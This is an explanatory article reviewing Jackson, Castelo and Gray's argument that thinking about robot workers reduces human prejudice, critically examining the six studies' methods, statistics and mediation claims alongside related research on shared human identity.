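# Joshua Conrad Jackson's argument that a robot workforce could reduce human prejudice

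## What is the argument that robot workers could make people less prejudiced?

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (*American Psychologist*, 2020), Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray argued that thinking about robot workers makes people less prejudiced against other humans, because a person of another race or religion seems familiar compared with a robot. The results of six studies, with 3,312 participants in total, were consistent with this claim.

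The claim is about what people think when they are reminded of robots. Jackson and his co-authors did not predict that automation will end prejudice, and they accepted that it may sometimes make prejudice worse.

### Two theories with opposite predictions

In psychology, an ingroup is a group a person sees themselves as part of, and an outgroup is one they don't. Two established theories of how people treat outgroups lead to opposite predictions about how automation would affect prejudice.

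According to realistic group conflict theory, hostility between groups comes from competition for scarce resources. On this account, if machines take over much of the work, locals and immigrants will compete for the remaining jobs and come to resent each other. As precedents, Jackson and colleagues cited the ethnic and class hostility that the Industrial Revolution sharpened in Europe and the United States, and the anti-Asian prejudice fed by the outsourcing of American jobs to India and China. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, points out that an imagined threat also ties loyalty to one's own group to hostility toward the other. She cites a study in which Black South Africans who identified more with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, with whom they perceived a conflict, but no worse of English whites.

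The common ingroup identity model, which Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues developed, starts from whom people count as "us". Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted a baseline for his research on prejudice, so he created groups with "no history, no competition, no clash of values", in the words of Hope College's *Why are social groups so important to us?* He expected members not to favour their own group, but they did. In experiments of this kind, people assigned to a group by coin flip rate that group more highly and give its members more money.

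If an arbitrary division between groups is enough to produce favouritism, then redrawing it should change whom people favour. Psychologists use the term recategorization for when people from separate groups come to see each other as members of one larger group. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), Gordon Allport drew a person's memberships as widening circles, with family near the centre and humankind as the outermost, and asked whether humankind could work as an ingroup. Jackson and his co-authors think it can. They use the word panhumanism for felt closeness to all other humans, whatever their race, religion or country.

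### The argument in four premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. People favour whomever they class as "us".
2. The class of "us" can widen.
3. Robots differ so much from humans that, with robots in view, the differences among humans look small.
4. People who feel part of one humanity show less prejudice.

To illustrate the third premise, Jackson and colleagues point out that Christians and Muslims hold different beliefs but are both made of flesh and blood, and that Latinos and Asians may eat different foods but both eat.

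That premise is new, whereas the other three come from decades of earlier work. It is a claim about contrast, which does shape how people describe groups. In *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict*, Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus (2007) describe an experiment in which Germans compared themselves with either Italians or the British. Participants tended to describe Germans as orderly and punctual when the comparison was with Italians, and as more easygoing and companionable when it was with the British. So it is quite plausible that a person asked to think about robots will describe humans by what robots lack.

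The premise that people favour "us" has good support, but Brewer argues that favouring one's own group is separate from disliking others. She and Donald Campbell studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa and found that almost all rated themselves above everyone else on traits such as honesty and friendliness. Yet how highly a group rated itself was essentially uncorrelated with how much distance it kept from outsiders. In Tajfel-style experiments, the bias nearly disappears when people hand out negative outcomes instead of rewards. If robots widened "us", more people would be treated well, but this would do less about hatred that never came from loyalty to one's own group. Brewer suspects that many of the more virulent forms of racism are of that sort.

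### Can "us" stretch to all humans, and does it help?

Brewer also doubts that people can feel much loyalty to very large groups. She argues that people want both to belong and to be distinct, and that they settle on groups that satisfy both wants. Being human does little to make anyone distinct, because the group excludes no one. A decent reply is that robots would make humanity distinctive, because they talk and work but aren't human. Brewer's other condition is harder to meet. She writes that people can be loyal to humanity as well as to a nation or religion, as long as the smaller groups don't see their interests as clashing. Workers competing for the jobs that machines have left would see such a clash.

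Experimenters can get people to identify more with humanity, at least for a while. In *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?*, participants looked at an image of the Earth and wrote about what it means to be human. They then scored higher than a control group on some items of a standard scale of identification with all humanity.

Whether that makes people treat outsiders better is less clear. Carmona, Guerra and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories*, ran two studies on willingness to help migrants. In a survey of 168 people from 25 countries, those who identified more strongly with "humans" were more willing to help. Kind people might score high on both, though the researchers adjusted for general altruism, political views and national identification. In an experiment with 224 people from 36 countries, the researchers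 brought the category "humans" to mind for some participants and not for others, but this did not change willingness to help. The correlation fits the fourth premise, but the experiment does not support it. A few studies even suggest the opposite effect. *At the roots of attribution of human rights to migrants* cites work in which a sense of shared humanness made people more willing to defend harm on moral grounds.

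Dovidio himself co-wrote a larger test in August 2026. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had white American adults, 658 of them in the final analysis, hold a five-round typed conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions:

- In the common-identity version, the chatbot argued that immigrants from Latin America and other people living in the United States form a single group.
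- In the dual-identity version, it argued that immigrants can be Latin American and American at once.
- In the separate-identity version, it stressed differences and possible conflicts.
- In the control version, it talked about technology in daily life.

Participants then rated how much they saw the immigrants as part of the same group as themselves, as both American and something else, or as a separate group. They also said how willing they were to give to immigrants and to act on their behalf, for example by petitioning, and they could sign up for emails from three organisations that help immigrants.

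The common-identity conversation weakened the view of immigrants as a separate group by about a third of a standard deviation compared with the control, and the dual-identity conversation had nearly as large an effect. Neither made people more likely to agree that immigrants and other Americans are one group. Recategorization means making that change, so the results support only half of the model.

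The conversations barely changed helping. Willingness to act was higher after the common-identity conversation than in the control group (p = .032, a gap that chance alone would produce about three times in a hundred), but the test across all four versions found no reliable difference. Willingness to give and email sign-ups did not change, though so few people signed up that a small effect could easily have been missed. Almost two thirds of the people in the common-identity version could not correctly say what the chatbot had mainly argued, and many of them mistook it for the dual-identity message. The researchers loosened their preregistered exclusion rule to keep the people who made that mistake. Under the original rule, the statistical link between seeing less separateness and being more willing to act was no longer significant.

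This result counts somewhat against the robot argument, because five rounds of tailored persuasion is a stronger treatment than a news article about robots, and it changed behaviour very little. But the shared identity was American, not human, and the chatbot only delivered the persuasion; nobody asked participants to compare people with machines. Jeboda and colleagues also chose one of the most divisive topics in American politics, and most participants brought up immigrants' legal status. A reminder of robots makes no case for immigrants, so it gives people less to argue against. It might therefore work better than open persuasion, or it might hardly affect views people already hold firmly.

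### The majority as the model human

Critics of the common ingroup identity model also worry that a shared identity can make relations between groups worse. According to the ingroup projection model of Wenzel and colleagues, people judge the groups inside a larger category by how well each fits its ideal member, and they tend to base that ideal on their own group's traits. A group that differs then looks like a poor example of what everyone should be. The experiment with Germans also showed this. When the participants' picture of Germans shifted, their picture of Europeans shifted the same way. Wenzel and colleagues also cite research in which white Americans automatically associated "American" more strongly with white people than with Black or Asian Americans.

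Applied to robots, the objection is that a white Christian who starts thinking "we are all human" may picture a human much like himself, and think less of Muslims for not fitting that picture.

The evidence is modest. Wenzel and colleagues pooled 29 tests with 1,842 participants and found that the more people saw their own group as typical of the larger group that included both, the worse their attitude to the other group (a correlation of about −.22). Many of the samples were Germans comparing themselves with Poles, Britons or Italians, or students comparing themselves with students of another subject, and a correlation cannot show which attitude came first. The chatbot experiment found no sign of a backfire. Wenzel and colleagues expect the backfire to be worst when people hold both identities at once, but the dual-identity conversation made immigrants seem less separate.

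Researchers disagree on whether projection extends to humanity as a whole. In *As high as it gets*, Reese, Berthold and Steffens (2016) found that people from a developed country saw their own group as more typical of all humans than they saw people from developing countries. Carmona and colleagues asked about fellow nationals and migrants and found no such difference for "humans".

The effect on prejudice probably depends largely on which human qualities robots bring to mind. Projection needs a clear ideal that one group can claim to fit better than another. If robots make people think of bodies and hunger, as in the paper's examples, there is little to project, because all groups share these equally. Thinking of reason, feeling or culture would be riskier, since people tend to see their own group's traits as more human than those of other groups.

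### The newspaper commentary and the reply in VICE

Jackson, Gray and Castelo also made their case to general readers, in a *Los Angeles Times* commentary of 1 January 2020 that the University of Alberta republished. They opened with Andrew Yang, then a Democratic presidential candidate, who feared that self-driving cars would put truck drivers out of work and bring riots. The authors granted that history gives him some support. But politicians often blame immigrants for jobs that machines took, they wrote, and people who knew about the robots might react differently. Humans will always divide "us" from "them", on their view, but who counts as "us" is flexible. (The commentary mentions seven experiments; the paper reports six studies, one of them a correlational survey.)

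Jackson and his co-authors compare the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which the people of Earth unite against invading aliens. The comparison is a little misleading, because the aliens unite people by trying to kill them, whereas Jackson and his co-authors say in the same commentary that robots need not seem threatening to have the effect. Uniting against a common enemy is a different mechanism from uniting in contrast to another group, and a less reliable one. Brewer argues that when groups already fear or despise each other, a shared threat can lead them to look for scapegoats instead of cooperating.

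Castelo himself used the language of common threat when he spoke to VICE. VICE's *Having Robot Co-Workers Will Make Us Less Racist, Researchers Think* argues that fighting racism is not so simple, because people absorb biases from infancy and have to work to unlearn them. It also objects that the study assumes humans sort themselves by race and religion without examining how those divisions arose. Enakshi Dua, a sociologist at York University, added that the research could not show how anyone would work through implicit bias, which people hold without being aware of it. She also worried that online surveys miss people without access to the technology.

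The objection about where group lines come from only partly succeeds, because the argument depends on those lines being able to change. Dua's point about implicit bias is harder to answer, because a person can report warmer feelings toward outsiders after being reminded of robots and still hold the biases they grew up with.

Castelo told VICE that robots "certainly aren't going to get rid of racism altogether". He added that for prejudice to fall, people have to know that robots are replacing human workers. If they do not, politicians can blame unemployment on foreigners, as he said Donald Trump was doing with Mexicans.

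## Did thinking about robots reduce prejudice in the experiments?

In Jackson and colleagues' Studies 2, 3 and 4, people reminded of robots expressed less prejudice than a comparison group. The effects were small, and most of the p-values were close to .05. The one very clear result, in Study 3, may only show that people used a rating scale differently.

Those three studies were experiments, and Study 1 was a survey. The researchers preregistered Studies 3 and 4, filing their hypotheses and designs in advance. They mention no preregistration for Studies 1 and 2.

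### Study 1: fear of robots and fear of outsiders

Jackson and colleagues recruited 181 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants rated how much anxiety five groups gave them, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a great deal). The groups were robots, people of a different race, people of a different religion, people of a different sexual orientation, and immigrants or foreign workers. The researchers averaged the ratings for the four human groups to measure outgroup anxiety.

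There were two other measures of prejudice. For outgroup aversion, participants said which of four such groups they would refuse to live near. For symbolic ethnocentrism, a measure of bias against immigrants adapted from a symbolic racism scale, they rated statements such as the claim that immigrants "have been pushing too fast for recognition".

People who were more anxious about robots scored lower on outgroup anxiety (r = −.18), outgroup aversion (r = −.16) and symbolic ethnocentrism (r = −.25). After the researchers adjusted for age, gender and conservatism, the link with outgroup aversion was no longer significant (p = .07), but the other two links still were.

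Even taken at face value, these correlations provide little evidence about what a reminder of robots does. Jackson and colleagues cite the historian Jill Lepore's remark that people tend to fear either immigrants or robots, but seldom both. Donald Trump, for example, warned about immigration, and Barack Obama about automation. Someone who already blames machines for lost jobs has less reason to blame foreigners, whether or not they feel closer to humanity. Jackson and colleagues do not test this alternative explanation.

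### How centring can create a negative correlation

A bigger problem is how the researchers prepared the data. They centred the answers, subtracting each person's average from each of their answers. The usual reason is that some people give high ratings to everything. Borg and Bardi explain that this habit inflates positive correlations and weakens negative ones, and centring is meant to remove this effect.

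Centring also creates negative correlations, because each person's centred answers always add up to zero, so a high score on one item has to come with lower scores on others. Suppose someone rates robots 6 and the four human groups 2, 2, 3 and 2. The average is 3, so the centred answers are 3, −1, −1, 0 and −1.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for *k* unrelated items that all have the same variance, σ²:

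- Subtracting the shared average gives any two items a covariance of −σ²/*k*, where it was zero before.
- The variance of each item falls to σ²(*k* − 1)/*k*.
- Dividing the first by the second gives a correlation of −1/(*k* − 1).

After centring, any two of five unrelated items therefore correlate at −1/4, or −.25. Cadwell (2015), in *Centering and Standardizing*, demonstrates the rule with simulated data and notes that the distortion is greatest with few items.

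Clemans (1966) showed in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* that centring produces exactly the same negative value when all the items correlate equally with each other as when they are unrelated. So people who worry more about robots might also worry more about immigrants, yet the centred data could show the reverse. Clemans strongly recommends against assuming that such a correlation has even the same sign as the one in the original scores.

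How far this affects Study 1 is unclear, because the article does not say which items went into each person's average, or whether the researchers centred the answers for the simple correlations or only for the later regressions. The simple correlations cannot have used answers centred on the average of just the five anxiety items, because the four human ratings would then add up to exactly minus the robot rating, and the correlation would be −1 instead of −.18.

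Perhaps the average covered the whole questionnaire. The article does not give the number of ethnocentrism statements, but if there were eight, the questionnaire had 17 items. When *k* unrelated items have equal variance, centring produces a correlation of −√(*m*/((*k* − 1)(*k* − *m*))) between one item and the average of *m* others. The robot item would then correlate at about −.14 with outgroup anxiety, −.14 with aversion and −.24 with ethnocentrism, even if fear of robots had nothing to do with prejudice. The published correlations are −.18, −.16 and −.25.

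That match is probably partly luck. The paper's three prejudice measures correlated positively with each other, at .12 to .52, whereas in this example they would correlate negatively. But the example shows that centring can produce correlations as large as the ones in the paper.

The article does not report the uncentred correlations, which would help but not settle the matter. *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, a review of the same practice in research on personal values, concludes that both centring and not centring can bias results. If the link between fear of robots and prejudice were negative both with and without centring, Study 1 would be some evidence, but as published it should count for very little.

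### Study 2: two articles about robots

For Study 2, Jackson and colleagues wrote two short news articles of the same length and format. "Robots: Here to Stay?" described robots increasingly taking human jobs. "Robots: Just a Fad?" described rising automation as largely a myth and said robots would never be able to do most human jobs. Each participant read one article and then answered the prejudice questions from Study 1. Because of a research assistant's error, the anxiety questions now allowed only yes-or-no answers.

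The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed 323. The readers of "Here to Stay" came out less prejudiced on each measure:

| Measure | "Here to Stay" | "Just a Fad" | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four outgroups that caused anxiety | .12 | .17 | .044 |
| Number of outgroups refused as neighbours | .38 | .59 | .048 |
| Symbolic ethnocentrism (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.40 | .09 |

The differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference for neighbours is equivalent to one in five "Fad" readers rejecting one more group.

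The study's main weakness, which Jackson and colleagues concede, is that it had no neutral condition. The "Here to Stay" article may have lowered prejudice, or the "Fad" article may have raised it. They do not mention a second problem, which is that both articles are about robots. If prejudice falls because people compare humans with robots, readers of either article could make that comparison. The groups differed in whether robots seemed to be taking over human work, so Study 2 tests the effect of that belief more than the effect of thinking about robots.

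The exclusions may also have biased the results. Two people did not finish, and the researchers removed 75 more, almost a fifth of the rest, for failing at least one of two questions about the article they had read. One question asked whether robots now hold more or fewer jobs than in 2000. Someone who had only skimmed the "Here to Stay" article could answer correctly from general knowledge, while someone who had skimmed the "Fad" article would probably get it wrong. The checks may therefore have removed more people, and different people, from the "Fad" group, which would undo some of the benefit of random assignment. If those people were less prejudiced than average, removing them would make the "Fad" group look more prejudiced even if neither article had any effect. The bias could also run the other way and hide a real effect. The article reporting the experiments does not give the number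 of people lost from each group.

The p-values of .044 and .048 are so close to .05 that a few participants more or less could change whether the results count as significant. None of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes, but that correction is a little harsh here because all three effects are in the same direction. A rough calculation from the printed effects and correlations suggests that a single score combining all three measures would have differed between the groups at about p = .02. That is stronger than any of the separate results, but still modest evidence from a study with no preregistered plan.

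The study was also rather small for detecting an effect of the size it found. Jackson and colleagues based the sample size on the weakest correlation in Study 1. If the true effect is only as large as the one in Study 2, an experiment of this size would reach p < .05 on a given measure only about half the time.

### Study 3: rating a robot as a son-in-law or surgeon

Study 3 had a proper control group, and its 599 participants read no article about automation. They rated how they would feel about members of four outgroups in five roles, on a sliding scale from 1 (very negatively) to 100 (very positively). The outgroups were people of a different religion, people of a different race, people of a different sexual orientation, and immigrants. The roles were the participant's son- or daughter-in-law, the manager of their company, a politician, a doctor operating on them, and the commander of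 the country's military.

The control group rated only these four groups. The other participants read beforehand that they would also evaluate robots, and they rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role too. On average, they rated the human outgroups 7.71 points higher than the control group did (p < .001). The standard error was 1.77, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 11 points.

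Chance is a poor explanation for a difference that clear, especially in a preregistered study. The statistical model also suits this comparison because it gives each participant their own average, and so doesn't treat 20 ratings from one person as ratings from 20 people.

The 7.71 points may reflect a change in how participants used the scale rather than in their opinion of immigrants. For example, a participant who would otherwise give an immigrant surgeon 60 might also have to rate a robot surgeon, give it 15, and then raise the immigrant to 70 to show how much better the immigrant is. This objection is an inference from the design, and Jackson and colleagues do not discuss it. The article also does not include the robot's average ratings, which would show whether participants put it near the bottom of the scale.

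A rating of the participant's own group would have helped. Prejudice is a difference between how people treat their own group and how they treat others, but Study 3 measured only the others. If robots simply push every human up the scale, someone of the participant's own race and religion would gain as well, and the difference might stay the same. (The own group might already be near 100, with little room to rise, so even this check would be imperfect.)

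In Study 6, Jackson and colleagues kept the same roles and outgroups but did not ask participants to rate a robot. They again found higher ratings, which makes the scale explanation somewhat less likely. But the study's introduction mentioned robots marrying people and running for office, so participants could still have had a robot in mind as the low point of the scale.

### Study 4: dividing money in an imaginary community

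Study 4 measured the difference between groups directly. The 729 participants each imagined being treasurer of a futuristic community where everyone received the same basic salary. The treasurer had $3,000 for bonuses. Participants saw photographs of 30 members one at a time, with job titles such as engineer, farmer and teacher, and gave each member between $0 and $200. An equal split would be $100 each.

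The members in the control condition were ten White, ten Black and ten Asian people. In the robot condition, the researchers added ten robots and showed each participant a random 30 of the 40 members, so about a quarter of the bonuses went to robots. Participants read that robots lived and worked beside humans with relatively equal status.

The table shows how much less the minority workers received than White workers, on average:

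| Comparison | Without robots | With robots | Change | p for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White workers, all participants | $4.67 | $1.29 | $3.37 | .02 |
| Asian and White workers, all participants | $2.58 | $1.18 | $1.40 | .32 |
| Minority and White workers, White participants only | $4.37 | $1.50 | $2.87 | .04 |

The first two comparisons followed the preregistered plan, and only the first showed a significant change. Jackson and colleagues suggest that discrimination against Asian workers was lower to begin with, so there was less for robots to reduce. The third comparison was sensible but unplanned. They added it after noticing that 185 participants were not White, and a Black or Asian worker might not be an outgroup for them.

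Measuring the gap between White and Black workers answers the main objection to Study 3, because an equal increase for everyone cannot explain a smaller gap. If seeing robots made people give every human $8 more, White and Black workers would both gain $8 and the gap would stay the same.

The racial gap could still shrink if participants placed all humans closer together, whatever their race, to leave plenty of room between humans and robots. The data could test this, because the difference between what participants gave engineers and what they gave farmers should then have shrunk too. If only the racial gap shrank, the paper's explanation would look much more plausible. Jackson and colleagues do not report the comparison.

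A more technical problem affects the p-values. Jackson and colleagues write that they analysed Study 4 in the same way as Study 3, with a model in which only each participant's overall average could vary. That model allows for some people being more generous than others, but it assumes that everyone in a condition discriminates by race to the same underlying degree.

This assumption caused no problem in Study 3, where the question was about overall averages, but in Study 4 the question is whether robots change the gap. The researchers assigned people, not individual bonuses, to conditions, so the evidence on that question comes from about 700 people. Yet the printed test has about 17,000 degrees of freedom, close to the number of bonuses that went to humans. If people differ in how much they discriminate, one group may by chance include more people who discriminate heavily. Some of that chance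 difference then appears in the model as an effect of robots, and the p-values are too small.

How much too small the standard errors are depends on how much the gap varies from person to person, which the article does not report. For the Black–White result, a standard error about 21% larger would push p above .05. For the result for White participants, about 5% larger would be enough. By a rough calculation, the 21% increase would occur if the underlying Black–White gap had a standard deviation of about $13 across participants, which is plausible when people can give anything from $0 to $200. Anyone with the data could check this by refitting the model and letting the gap vary from person to person.

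Jackson and colleagues also write that White participants in the robot condition gave "equally" to minority and White workers, but the data don't establish that. These participants gave minority workers $1.50 less on average, with a 95% confidence interval from $3.62 less to 61 cents more, so discrimination may have disappeared or fallen only slightly. The money and the community were imaginary, although the paper presents the task as a test of behaviour.

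### The missing 290 participants

The abstract gives a total of 3,312 participants, but the samples in the article (181, 323, 599, 729, 583 and 607) add up to 3,022, which is 290 fewer. This is probably not a typesetting error, because an earlier version of the abstract by Jackson and colleagues also gives 3,312.

Adding back the 77 people lost from Study 2 explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from a pilot study that the researchers ran before Study 6, though the article doesn't give the pilot's size. Counting the pilot would also explain why they mentioned seven experiments in their newspaper commentary. This is a guess, however, and the article contains at least one copying error, since the ages and numbers of men and women listed for Study 5 are identical to those for Study 2, which had a much smaller sample.

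Study 4 has a similar discrepancy. The article reports 29,040 ratings, but 729 people making 30 decisions each would produce 21,870. Since 29,040 is 726 times 40, the figure may count all 40 photographs for each person, including those they never saw. The degrees of freedom are far lower than 29,040, so the significance tests do not seem to have included the extra entries.

These discrepancies do not change any of the results, but independent replications might. No other team appears to have published a direct replication of any of the four studies, meaning a repeat with the same method and measures. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) came closest in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*. They reused the news-page method from Study 2 but measured willingness to help, and found that participants became less willing to help an outgroup.

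## Does a sense of shared humanity explain the effect?

A sense of shared humanity may explain the effect, but the evidence is weaker than Jackson and colleagues suggest. In their Studies 5 and 6, people reminded of robots felt closer to other humans, and people who felt closer to other humans were less prejudiced. Neither study shows that the closeness caused the lower prejudice, and in Study 5 the reminder had no detectable overall effect on prejudice.

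### How a mediation test works

Both studies used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the treatment is a reminder of robots, the intermediate variable is panhumanism, and the outcome is prejudice. The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate how much the reminder changes panhumanism. Call this *a*.
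2. Among people who got the same treatment, estimate how much prejudice differs for each extra point of panhumanism. Call this *b*.
3. Multiply the two. The product, *a* × *b*, is the indirect effect.
4. Subtract the indirect effect from the total effect. The remainder is the direct effect.

The total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. If a reminder raises panhumanism by 2 points, and each point of panhumanism goes with 3 points less prejudice, the indirect effect is a drop of 6 points. If prejudice falls by 10 points in total, the other 4 points are the direct effect.

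The path from panhumanism to prejudice, *b*, is the weakest part of the explanation. The researchers assigned the reminder at random, so a difference in panhumanism between the conditions comes either from the reminder or from chance. But they didn't assign panhumanism at random, and people who feel close to humanity may also be kinder, or more inclined to give generous answers on questionnaires. Either would lower their prejudice scores. The causation could also run backwards, if the reminder makes someone warmer toward immigrants and that warmth makes them feel closer to humanity. The model's fit can't show which direction is right, because a model that connects all three variables fits the data perfectly whichever way the arrow between panhumanism and prejudice points.

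A better test would change panhumanism itself and see whether prejudice changes too. Carmona and colleagues came close to this when they brought the category "humans" to mind for some participants, but willingness to help migrants did not change.

### Study 5: more panhumanism, the same prejudice

In Study 5, 583 people on Mechanical Turk each wrote five or six sentences. Some wrote about the growing robot workforce, some about a time they had been very anxious, and some about what they had eaten for breakfast. The anxiety essay was a sensible addition because it tests whether any unpleasant thought would have the same effect as thinking about robots. The anxiety and breakfast groups gave similar answers, so Jackson and colleagues combined them into one comparison group.

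Participants then dragged 13 labels into two boxes. One label was "you", and the others included immigrants, Muslims, Christians, gay people, people with a disease, and extremists of the left and right. The panhumanism score was the number of groups they put in the same box as "you".

People who had written about robots counted about one more group as part of their own (*a* = 1.00, p = .004). People who included more groups scored lower on all three prejudice measures from Study 1, and all three indirect effects were significant. But writing about robots had no total effect on any of the measures. The robot group scored 0.05 points higher on outgroup anxiety, which was measured on a seven-point scale (p = .73).

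These results are compatible, because the 95% confidence interval for the total effect on anxiety runs from about −0.20 to 0.30, which includes the drop of 0.12 that the indirect effect implies. Study 5 was too imprecise to detect a reduction that small. But Jackson and colleagues summarize the result by writing that the reminder increased panhumanism, "which in turn reduced prejudice", and they did not observe a reduction in prejudice.

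Jackson and his coauthors suggest that the effect may be missing because of sampling error or because the dragging task was so novel and absorbing that it weakened the essay's influence. Sampling error is the simpler explanation, and the second is a problem for their theory. If panhumanism lowers prejudice, people whose panhumanism had just risen should have been less prejudiced when they answered the next few questions, unless the feeling had already faded.

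The dragging task also measures something rather close to the prejudice it is supposed to explain. Its labels name particular groups and don't mention humanity. Someone who drags "immigrants" away from "you" has already expressed an attitude to immigrants, and the prejudice questions are also about immigrants, so some of *b* may come from measuring the same attitude twice.

### A discrepancy in the Study 5 numbers

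The reported direct effects are inconsistent with the other figures. For outgroup anxiety, the indirect effect is 1.00 × −0.12 = −0.12. If the total effect is 0.05, the direct effect has to be 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. The total effect has a standard error of 0.13, and the direct effect's should be about the same. That gives a p-value of roughly .2 for the direct effect, but Jackson and colleagues report p-values above .65 for all three direct effects.

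| Measure | Indirect effect | Printed total effect | Direct effect this implies | Rough p for the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgroup anxiety | −0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 | .2 |
| Outgroup aversion | −0.02 | −0.008 | 0.012 | .6 |
| Symbolic ethnocentrism | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 | .2 |

The figures the article lists as total effects may actually be the direct effects. Their p-values (.73, .75 and .65) are close to those reported for the direct effects. If so, the real total effect for anxiety would be 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07, which is in the predicted direction but still far from significant.

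This is a guess from the arithmetic, and rerunning the model on the raw data would settle it. The main result is the same under both readings, because none of the total effects would be significant.

### Study 6: is the effect "fully mediated"?

Study 6 was preregistered and used a simpler measure of panhumanism. Participants saw six pairs of circles, labelled "You" and "Humanity", that overlapped to different degrees, and picked the pair that best described them. They also rated the same outgroups in the same roles as in Study 3, again on a 100-point scale.

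Among the 607 participants, those who had read about robots rated the outgroups 5.19 points higher (p = .003), so this time there was a total effect. They also chose circles that overlapped 0.65 of a step more (p < .001), and each additional step of overlap was associated with ratings 3.16 points higher. The indirect effect is therefore 0.65 × 3.16, or about 2.05 points.

The data don't justify Jackson and colleagues' conclusion that panhumanism "fully mediated" the effect. They base it on the direct effect no longer being significant after they adjusted for panhumanism (p = .07). But the indirect effect is about 40% of the total, and the direct effect is the remaining 3.14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 6.5. The data are therefore compatible with no direct effect, but also with one as large as the total effect. "Partly mediated" would be a fair description,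 if *b* is causal at all.

They also write that prejudice fell significantly only among people who displayed more panhumanism. A mediation analysis cannot show that either, because each participant reported their panhumanism only once, after reading the prompt. Nobody knows whose panhumanism had risen.

The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem. Participants read a few lines about robots that might marry people, take jobs and run for office, followed by an instruction to "consider how you might feel about other humans" as robots spread. The circles measure very nearly the same thing, so some participants may have worked out what the researchers hoped to find. Others may have felt closer to humanity largely because they had just been asked to think about it, rather than because of the robots.

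The control group, by contrast, began by reading that people differ in whom they want as leaders and doctors, and that the survey would measure these differences. So one group thought about humans as a whole while the other thought about disagreement among humans. A fairer control prompt would have asked people how they feel about other humans, without mentioning robots.

Study 6 did improve on the earlier studies' recruitment. Jackson and colleagues oversampled Black and Hispanic Americans, for a sample of 222 White, 173 Black and 153 Hispanic participants. They found no significant racial differences in the effect on either panhumanism or prejudice, and concluded that robots had a similar effect across racial groups.

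The samples were too small to establish whether the effect differed by participants' race or ethnicity. The estimated effect on outgroup ratings was almost identical for White and Black participants, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6 points in each direction, which is more than the total effect. The estimated effect was about 4 points larger for Hispanic participants than for White participants, also with a margin of about 6 points.

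### How big is the pooled effect?

Jackson and colleagues pooled the results of their own studies in an internal meta-analysis. The average effect was a correlation of *r* = −.13, equivalent to a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between the groups (*d* = −0.26).

A difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation is small. If prejudice scores follow a bell curve, it means that:

- the average person reminded of robots is less prejudiced than about 60% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect;
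- if you pick one person at random from each group, the one reminded of robots is the less prejudiced of the two about 57% of the time;
- the two groups' scores overlap by about 90%.

A small shift in prejudice can matter if it reaches millions of people and lasts. But the experiments measured prejudice in the same session as the reminder, so they don't show whether the shift lasts until the next day.

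Pooling makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove the flaws of the individual studies. If the ratings in Study 3 rose because people used the scale differently, or those in Study 6 because of the prompt, the pooled average is also too large. The authors also found no significant variation in the effect across studies, but with so few studies the test would detect only large differences.

### Do machines make humans seem more alike?

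The argument assumes that the contrast with robots makes people notice what humans have in common. Other researchers have examined this assumption more directly, with mixed results.

Surveys of Chinese adults published in 2023 offer some support. Participants reported how much they used AI and how strongly they identified with all humans and with Chinese people. The researchers subtracted the second identification score from the first. They distinguished "exposure", which meant using AI products that take little understanding, from "experience", which meant hands-on use that requires some grasp of how AI works. In a survey of 806 people, those with more experience identified more with humankind (*r* = .30). In another survey, of 981 people, the link was weaker (β = .14) but remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, time abroad and the belief that AI will take most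 jobs.

Exposure showed the opposite pattern in the larger survey, where people who used more everyday AI products identified slightly less with humankind. The researchers suggest that people have to understand AI before they can see it as a separate kind of being. If so, having more machines around would not be enough to bring humans together. But the negative link is weak evidence because it appeared after adjustment for experience, which overlaps with exposure. In the survey of 806 people, exposure on its own had no significant link with identification.

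The surveys can't show that AI changed anyone's identity, either. More than a quarter of the 981 participants had studied AI, and they may differ from other people in many ways. Because of the subtraction, someone can also score high by feeling less attached to China. A further survey of 177 people found a much stronger correlation among Americans (.71) than among Chinese participants (.36). It didn't use the subtraction, so people who give high ratings to everything would have raised both correlations.

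Experiments by Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, suggest the opposite. They build on an older finding that when people think of an example, their judgement moves away from it if it clearly belongs to a different category (contrast) and toward it if it seems to belong to the same one (assimilation). Kim and McGill argue that a machine with apparent feelings seems nearly human, so people's idea of a human shifts toward the machine and becomes a little more mechanical.

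In one of their five preregistered experiments, 451 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing, which suggests feeling, or doing parkour. Some of them also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Everyone then rated people in general on items such as being "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, mean that participants saw less humanity in people:

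| Description of the robot | After the dancing video | After the parkour video | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 | .011 |
| Superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 | .008 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human when it had ordinary abilities and more human when it had superhuman vision. Only the second result fits the contrast that Jackson and colleagues have in mind.

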